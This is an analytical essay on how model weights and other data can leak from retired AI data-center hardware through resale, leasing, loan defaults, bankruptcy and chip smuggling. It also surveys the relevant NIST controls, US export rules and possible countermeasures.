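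In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, a 2024 post about protecting model weights, OpenAI listed rules for destroying data and a ban on carrying data-bearing devices in and out among the physical security measures that AI data centers need. It also proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach an approved GPU. If a provider did this consistently, any copies left on local drives would be useless without the key.

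No AI lab seems to have disclosed the following:

- whether its contracts forbid the resale of drives that held its weights
- whether it may send someone to watch the erasure or destruction
- how it finds out that a server it used has been retired
- whether anyone clears the management controllers and network cards of those servers

Large labs negotiate their own contracts, so their terms may be much stricter than any that providers publish. They could afford to have their drives destroyed. If the eight used data drives in a server are worth $4,000, as in the earlier example, a lab could compensate a provider for destroying the drives from 10,000 servers with $40 million, compared with the $5 billion the servers would have cost at about $500,000 each.

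### GPU rental firms and leased servers

A GPU rental firm has to erase a server's drives between customers, long before it sells them. If it does this reliably, it has already done most of the erasing by the time it retires the server. The server still holds data that customers cannot reach, such as the firm's own logs, the settings in the management controller and the contents of the drive on a BlueField card. It also holds the last customer's data if the firm normally erases drives when a new customer arrives instead of when the old one leaves.

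CoreWeave and Lambda both advertise SOC 2 audits, so criterion CC6.5 applies to them too. But there seems to be no public count of the servers that any large rental firm has retired, and no description of the erasure method as specific as Google's. This may be partly because these firms bought most of their machines recently and can still rent them out, so few have had to clear a whole data hall.

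Some rental companies don't control the hardware they rent out. Vast.ai runs a marketplace where owners, ranging from professional data centers to individuals with a few GPUs, rent out their machines. An owner can sell a machine at any time, and a customer may not know who the owner is. The low price justifies that risk for a hobby project, but not for a closed model or hospital records.

Leasing separates the data from the owner of the hardware in a more orderly way. A leasing company buys the servers, and the rental firm returns them when the lease ends. The leasing company wants complete, working machines that it can sell or lease again, so the rental firm may have to pay for any drives it destroys. This gives the rental firm a reason to purge the drives instead, ideally while the servers are still in its racks. Data may be left on the drives if each company thinks the other will purge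 them, as happened with the cash machine from the Chicago bank in Garfinkel's study.

A chipmaker can also be the tenant. The Information reported in September 2025 that NVIDIA had agreed to rent back thousands of its own GPUs from Lambda in deals worth about $1.5 billion. NVIDIA would have its research on the servers, but Lambda would decide when to dispose of them.

### Hardware pledged to lenders

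Rental firms often borrow against their GPUs. CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion in 2023 with its H100s as collateral, and Lambda arranged a loan of up to $500 million on similar terms in 2024. If a borrower stops paying, the lender can take the hardware and sell it.

In the United States, Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted with small variations, governs a lender's sale of collateral after a default. The lender may sell the collateral in its present condition or after any commercially reasonable preparation, and every aspect of the sale must be commercially reasonable. These rules are meant to protect the borrower and other creditors from a sale at too low a price, and they don't mention data. A lender could argue that the law allows it to sell servers as they are, while a customer could argue that privacy law or the customer's contract required erasure first.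 No court seems to have decided this question for AI servers.

A lender would often prefer to leave the machines where they are, because a rental firm's contract with a large AI lab may be worth more than its used GPUs and has value only if the servers keep running. The lender might therefore transfer the whole business to another operator, possibly without the servers ever being switched off. The data then stays in use, under an operator the customer did not choose. This mainly affects who has administrator access, and the customer at least has a chance to find out. Old data is in more danger when no customer wants the machines any more and the lender sells them in lots.

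| Event | Who sells the hardware | Whose data may be on it | Who would normally be expected to erase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud replaces its own servers | The cloud, or an ITAD firm | The cloud's customers | The cloud |
| A lease ends | The leasing company | The rental firm's customers | The rental firm |
| A borrower defaults | The lender or its agent | The borrower's customers | The borrower, if it still has staff |
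| A rental firm goes bankrupt | The firm or a court-appointed trustee | The firm's customers | The firm or the trustee |

### Bankruptcy sales

In a US bankruptcy, the company or a trustee sells the company's property to pay creditors. The Bankruptcy Code has one rule aimed at data. If a company told individuals that it would not pass on their personal information, it can sell that information only if the sale keeps the promise, or after the court has considered the sale with advice from an independent privacy ombudsman. The court appointed an ombudsman in 2025 when the genetic testing company 23andMe sold its customers' data.

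That rule works when everybody knows that data is for sale, but nobody selling a pallet of servers thinks of it as selling personal information. The rule also doesn't cover model weights, source code or passwords, which are not personal information. Because it was written for a company's dealings with individuals, a business that rents GPUs has to rely on its contract.

A contract that requires the rental firm to erase a customer's data may not help much either, because a bankrupt company can reject its contracts. Rejection counts as a breach, which usually leaves the customer with an unsecured claim for money. An AI start-up might recover ten cents on the dollar some years later, and its weights would still be on the drives. Privacy laws continue to apply in bankruptcy, so a trustee who released patients' records could face legal consequences, but the trustee may not know that the records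 are there.

Lack of access is a bigger obstacle to erasing servers than lack of money. If a technician spends ten minutes on each of 500 servers, erasing them all takes about 83 hours of work. At early 2026 prices, 500 used eight-H100 servers would sell for at least $75 million. But the technician needs power, a network connection and administrator passwords. If the landlord has cut off the electricity and the staff who knew the passwords have left, someone has to pull 5,000 drives by hand, assuming ten drives per server as in a DGX B200.

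Customers can protect their data in advance by encrypting it on rented drives with a key they keep elsewhere. The server then has to fetch the key each time it starts. A customer who loses access can delete the key without anyone's cooperation, which amounts to a cryptographic erase. The customer does not need to know whether the provider owns the hardware, leases it or has pledged it to a bank. This method is more work than using the provider's default encryption, and it fails if a program writes the key or unencrypted files to another drive.

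### What AI security guidance asks

The best-known guidance on protecting models, RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, has little on retired hardware. It defines five security levels, from SL1, at which a company can stop amateurs, to SL5, at which it could withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The overview tables for levels 2 to 5 mention disposal only for printed material. Printed notes can reveal a model's design or a password, but an attacker would need a drive to get the weights.

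RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems. This indirectly reduces the risk of leaks from retired hardware, because fewer drives hold the weights and the company is more likely to know which ones they are. It works better for stored copies of a model than for the copies on the thousands of servers that run it for users.

In March 2026 a draft standard for SL5, meant to protect against attacks by states, set out requirements in ten families of controls. None of the families covers protecting storage media, and the draft has no control for disposing of components. The draft concentrates on what SL5 needs beyond ordinary good practice and leaves most existing baseline controls to be mapped later, so a later version may well cover disposal.

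Guo and Tomlinson also leave disposal out of the fourteen threats and challenges in their NIST draft, SP 800-239. This is a defensible priority because the draft covers data centers in operation, where an attacker can steal a model today without waiting several years for the hardware to be sold. But a manager who uses one of these documents as a checklist will find no item on old drives and may assume that nothing is required.

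### The controls that already exist

NIST covered disposal well before it wrote about AI, in control MP-6 of SP 800-53, its general catalog of security controls. MP-6 requires organizations to sanitize media before disposing of it, releasing it from their control or letting someone reuse it. The method must be strong enough for the sensitivity of the information. The requirement applies whether or not the media is removable, and NIST lists network components as one example of where it can be found. A BlueField card with its own drive is clearly covered.

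For the most sensitive systems, NIST adds stricter requirements to MP-6. The organization has to review, approve, track, document and verify each act of sanitization, and test the equipment and procedures it uses. NIST also offers the option of requiring two qualified people to carry out the sanitization together, but doesn't include it in the standard sets of controls. This would be sensible for drives that held a company's best model.

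Under a second control, SR-12, an organization chooses and uses methods for disposing of data, documents, tools and system components. NIST explains that disposal can happen at any point in a system's life, and it names complete servers with permanent storage as a way for sensitive information to escape. Together, MP-6 and SR-12 cover the drive and the rest of the machine. NIST includes both in its minimum sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

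Two more controls address problems that erasure rules alone would miss. MA-2 requires an organization to remove specified information from equipment before sending it away for repair, including failed drives returned to the manufacturer. CM-8 requires an accurate inventory of components, which an owner needs to find missing drives.

| Problem | Control in SP 800-53 | What an AI operator would have to do |
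|---|---|---|
| A data drive with weights on it | MP-6 | Purge or destroy it and keep a record |
| A complete server going to a reseller | SR-12, MP-6 | Clear the controller, TPM and network cards as well |
| A failed drive under warranty | MA-2 | Remove the data first, or keep the drive |
| A spare drive in a drawer | CM-8 | Have its serial number on the inventory |

SP 800-53 is binding mainly on US federal agencies and the companies that work for them. Cloud providers that sell to the government have to show that they meet its controls through a program called FedRAMP. AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all have FedRAMP authorizations for some of their services, and customers of those services can inherit the provider's disposal controls instead of carrying them out themselves. A private AI lab or GPU rental firm with no government work doesn't have to follow SP 800-53 unless a customer's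 contract requires it.

Even an operator that follows the controls has to work out much of the detail, because NIST leaves each organization to specify which components they cover and how to sanitize them. For an eight-GPU server, this requires a list of every part that keeps data without power, and that list is not always public. AI guidance could save each company some work by including such lists for common servers, with a tested way to clear each part.

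## Where resale overlaps with illegal export of AI chips

US export law limits where the owner of a retired AI server can sell it, because the accelerators inside may need a license to leave the country. Three recent US smuggling cases involve at least $970 million in alleged illegal shipments and attempted shipments. Resellers, brokers and shipping companies appear throughout these cases, and the same kinds of company handle used equipment. But smuggling adds to the risk of a leak only if the server is second-hand and still holds data from its earlier use, because a new server has never held an AI company's data.

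### The rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export license. For some years, sellers have needed a license to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The same applies to other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia. BIS can grant licenses, so a shipment to China can be legal.

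The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of countries for which sellers need a license. The bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk that goods in these countries will be diverted to a buyer or country the rules forbid. Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States are exempt if certain reporting requirements are met. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries.

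The license requirement covers exports, reexports and transfers within a country. A company in Los Angeles that ships an old H100 server to a dealer in Kuala Lumpur is exporting it. An operator in Japan that sells one to a Thai buyer is reexporting it, and a Malaysian data center that sells one to another Malaysian company is making an in-country transfer. All three sales now need a license unless the buyer qualifies for the exemption.

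BIS classifies AI chips mainly by performance, so a used H100 needs the same export license as a new one.

The new rule can also affect people who already own the hardware. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, a license is now required when a data center provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. This applies even if the current owner had no part in the original export. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which for one chip is roughly

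TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers. A rental firm in Southeast Asia could buy that many used servers and would then need a license to rent them all to Chinese customers. The rule is in force, but BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and may revise it.

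A sale inside the United States is not normally an export, so the first seller may not need an export license. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. This is resale in the ordinary sense, but it is unclear whether the chips had already been used.

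### Six prosecutions

The table shows the main US cases of 2025 and 2026. Except where a defendant has pleaded guilty, these are allegations.

| Case | Alleged size | Alleged route to China | New or used | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | New | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, one at large |
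| EarthMade | Over $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Not stated | Owner arrested in October 2026 |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million | US warehouses, some goods via Hong Kong | Not stated | A man and his company pleaded guilty, two others charged |
| Thai companies | 750 servers, about $170 million | Thailand | Almost certainly new | Purchase failed, three people charged |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s | A Florida company posing as the buyer | Not stated, supplier was a distributor | Four people charged in November 2025 |
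| ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars | Malaysia | Not stated | Two people arrested in August 2025 |

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) describes the largest case. It does not name the server manufacturer, but EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) identifies it as Supermicro. Prosecutors accuse Supermicro co-founder Wally Liaw, broker Willy Sun, and Steven Chang, who managed Supermicro's Taiwan office, of arranging for a Southeast Asian company to pose as the final user. That company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went to China. At least $510 million worth went there in a few weeks of spring 2025.

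EconoTimes reports that Supermicro's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers during an audit in August 2025, but prosecutors say these were replicas that didn't work. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, security cameras recorded Sun and another broker moving serial-number stickers onto the replicas. The real servers were new, because the front company had ordered them from the manufacturer.

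Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts and must give evidence if prosecutors ask. Liaw denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large, and Supermicro is not a defendant. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 B300 servers reached China.

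In a case involving a smaller seller, prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, of smuggling GPU servers using false paperwork and shipments through third countries (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) identifies the company as EarthMade Computer. According to the indictment, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped to Kuala Lumpur, and an accomplice later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China.

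Neither prosecutors nor Kovar says whether EarthMade's 27 servers were new. The price of about $281,000 each doesn't show whether they were. It is believable for new eight-GPU machines, but used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 each during the shortage of mid-2024. EarthMade's website offers a range of Supermicro-based servers, which makes new equipment more likely.

The Department of Justice's *San Gabriel Man Arrested on Federal Charges* (2026), a second announcement of Lui's arrest, quotes an official who mentions dummy servers. The official's statement appears almost word for word in the Supermicro announcement, so it may be a copying error and is weak evidence that EarthMade used dummy servers.

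Operation Gatekeeper involved GPUs but, as far as the charges show, not complete servers. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company pleaded guilty in October 2025. They and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Gong's workers allegedly replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN, and the shipping papers described the goods as generic computer parts. The network got some of its GPUs through straw purchasers, who buy on behalf of a hidden customer. Straw purchasers could buy from a used-equipment dealer as easily as from a distributor, but the announcement does not specify which kind of seller supplied these GPUs.

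The Department of Justice charged four people in the Janford Realtor case in November 2025. Janford Realtor was supposedly a property company but had never completed a sale, according to EconoTimes. The Edge Singapore reports that the group exported 400 A100s between October 2024 and January 2025, and that law enforcement stopped two further exports. The A100 model was more than four years old by then, so some of the chips could have been second-hand. But one defendant owned a distributor licensed to sell NVIDIA GPUs, according to Fortune (2025), which suggests the chips were unsold stock instead.

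The two remaining cases add little about used equipment. The Department of Justice says three people used the names of Thai companies to order 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, from a California hardware company in October 2023. In the ALX Solutions case, the Department of Justice (2025) alleges that two Chinese nationals sent chips through Malaysia.

None of the six cases is known to involve servers retired from an AI company or cloud provider. This offers only limited reassurance, because the alleged shipments took place between 2023 and 2025, when H100 servers were new and few owners had any to retire.

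### Dealers and repair shops in China

There is better evidence of a trade in used chips inside China. Reporters from the hardware review site Gamers Nexus spent about three weeks in Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan for *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). They met middlemen who connect suppliers with buyers, and repair shops that salvage components from dead GPU boards. Some shops rebuild cards with more memory than NVIDIA's own versions. Gamers Nexus does not consider the shops part of the black market, because they just repair whatever customers bring in, including export-controlled GPUs.

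The reporters also found people buying hardware in the United States. One, a Chinese national living there, bought graphics cards, removed the GPUs and shipped them to Chinese companies, which breaks US export law. Another drove around several western states and tested GPUs in the car.

Used AI hardware can cross borders illegally, but the GPUs and salvaged memory chips in this trade are among the parts least likely to leak a model.

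Some second-hand hardware in China also arrived legally. NVIDIA launched the A100 in 2020, two years before the main US controls, so Chinese companies could buy it openly at first. When they sell servers containing those chips, any data left on the drives is probably their own. A large second-hand market in China is therefore not evidence that data from American AI labs is reaching China.

At least one reseller has also offered complete servers. Amir (2026), in *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*, reported on December 1 that the reseller claimed to have the machines ready to ship to Russia, and that the new US rule had unsettled the reseller. This was a sales pitch, so the servers may not exist. If they do, they are probably new or nearly new, since the B300 is a recent model. Sending them from Malaysia to Russia without a license would be illegal whatever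 their age.

### How a leak could follow the same route

Smuggling does not affect whether the previous owner erased a server, since that normally happens, or fails to happen, before the first sale. The risk therefore depends on how many of the smuggled machines are used. Suppose that smugglers move 1,000 servers, of which 5 percent are used. If half of the used ones still have their drives, and one in five of those escaped erasure, the number with readable data is

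1,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5

If half of the 1,000 were used, the number would be 50. These percentages are invented, and nobody appears to have measured them.

The share of used machines could well grow once today's hardware reaches the second-hand market. Enforcement against the sale of new servers may also push buyers in China toward old ones. Old A100 servers there reached $82,000 after a crackdown on smuggling, compared with about $14,500 for a used eight-A100 board on eBay. The comparison is rough because a board is not a complete server, but the price gap is wide enough to allow a large profit.

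Bankruptcy sales are the most worrying overlap between resale and smuggling, because the machines may still hold data and the seller wants to raise money quickly. A buyer acting for a smuggler can outbid a local refurbisher because the servers are worth more abroad. To the seller, this buyer looks like a legitimate company with a US address.

Smuggling also makes a leak harder to discover and reverse. A buyer told Morgan Stanley about the data left on its old disks, but someone who illegally imported a server would have good reason to keep quiet. The former owner might also hesitate to report the loss, because doing so could draw attention to its own part in an illegal export.

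The custody record, which lists who held each machine and when, would help little. Suppose an AI lab discovers a year later that one rack of servers missed erasure. The disposal firm can name the company that bought the rack, but if that company was a front, its records may give a false destination. Somebody may then have repacked the servers in unmarked boxes, as in the Supermicro case, or replaced the labels, as in Operation Gatekeeper. Even if the lab traced the servers to China, it would have little chance of getting them back.

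The final buyer may also be better able to recover leftover data than an ordinary second-hand customer. In the EarthMade announcement, an FBI official says Lui allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government. A state agency that received a used server this way could have specialists examine the drives, even if it bought the server only for its computing power.

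### Whether the drives travel with the machines

No public account of a smuggling case seems to describe what happened to the drives. The Supermicro, EarthMade and Thai cases involved complete servers, so any drives installed at the factory probably stayed in place. The GPUs in Operation Gatekeeper and the Janford case would have had no drives unless somebody shipped whole machines described as GPUs.

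A smuggler who obtained used servers would have reason to keep the drives, because working drives have become expensive and a server that starts up is easier to test and sell. But old logs could identify the previous owner and help investigators trace the machine, which would be a reason to remove or wipe the drives. Doing so would also protect the former owner's data, unless the smuggler had copied it first.

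A server without its data drives could still leak passwords and keys from its smaller parts, but a smuggled board of GPUs would have almost none of those parts.

### Whether exported weights are controlled

An AI lab's model weights could leave the country on a forgotten drive, and for a time in 2025 US export rules had a category for model weights, ECCN 4E091 (Cleary Trade Watch, 2025). BIS created it that January as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for AI chips. The category covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, so only the largest closed models would have qualified.

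BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It formally withdrew the rule in November 2026, stating that it had never enforced it. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the withdrawal removed ECCN 4E091, the separate export category for model weights.

Other export rules may still apply. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has long treated physically shipping software abroad as an export, whether it is source code or the object code that machines run. Weights are numbers, not code, but BIS could still treat them as technical information. Some rules also restrict a much wider range of goods when the buyer is a foreign military or a blacklisted company. No one appears to have tested how these rules apply to weights left by accident on a used drive.

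Export rules for AI chips are strictest about parts that lose their data without power. They cover accelerators and the computers that contain them, but not ordinary SSDs. An owner who takes apart a used H100 server in California needs a license to send the GPU board to Malaysia, but could normally send the data drives there without one, even if they held a complete copy of a closed model.

Restoring the export-control category for model weights would close this legal gap but do little to stop accidental exports, because a company that doesn't know its weights are on a drive will not apply for a license to export them.

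### Buyer screening

Before selling controlled chips, a company can check who the buyer is, who owns the buyer and how the buyer plans to use the chips. The November rule requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to make these checks, including checks for direct or indirect owners in embargoed countries.

Screening seems to have worked in the Thai case. NVIDIA and Supermicro alerted law enforcement, according to The Daily Signal, and the attempted purchases appeared to have failed by February 2024. Janford Realtor would also have looked suspicious to a careful seller, since property companies rarely need hundreds of AI chips. But screening is much weaker when insiders help the buyer, as Liaw and Chang allegedly did.

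Screening buyers of used equipment protects data only a little. It makes an unerased drive less likely to go straight to a criminal or a foreign state, but an approved buyer can read the drive just as easily and may resell the server to someone nobody has checked. Small dealers and liquidators also have fewer staff than NVIDIA to investigate customers.

### Serial-number tracking

Manufacturers give each server, GPU and drive a serial number. If investigators find a smuggled server in China, they may be able to use its number to trace the company that first bought it. Inspectors can also compare the numbers in a warehouse with the sales records, but the replicas in the Supermicro case show that reading the stickers is not enough.

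Switching the servers on would make inspections more reliable. A replica that doesn't work would fail at once, and a recent NVIDIA data center GPU can prove its identity with a private key built into the chip, which changing a sticker does not alter. Inspecting thousands of servers this way would take much longer than counting boxes, but a random sample might be enough. If half of the servers were replicas, switching on ten chosen at random would have a 99.9 percent chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of exposing at least one.

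Tracking serial numbers protects data only if the owner records the drives' numbers as well as the GPUs' and checks them against its erasure records. Export investigators mainly want to know where the GPUs went, so a tracking system designed for export control might not record drives.

### Location checks

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called after the Janford arrests for a law requiring location verification, The Edge Singapore reports. One proposed method measures how quickly a chip answers a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its private key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

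maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of it, which rules out mainland China. A slow response proves much less, since the network may be busy.

Location checks could have exposed the Supermicro scheme, because the replicas could not have responded and the real servers would have responded from too far away. But these checks locate only the GPU, and only while it is switched on and connected. Someone could still remove the drives and read them in another computer without starting the GPU.

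A location check could help protect encrypted weights if an outside key server released the key only to GPUs in approved places. But most of the protection would come from the encryption, because once the owner had taken a retired GPU off the approved list, the key server would refuse it wherever it was.
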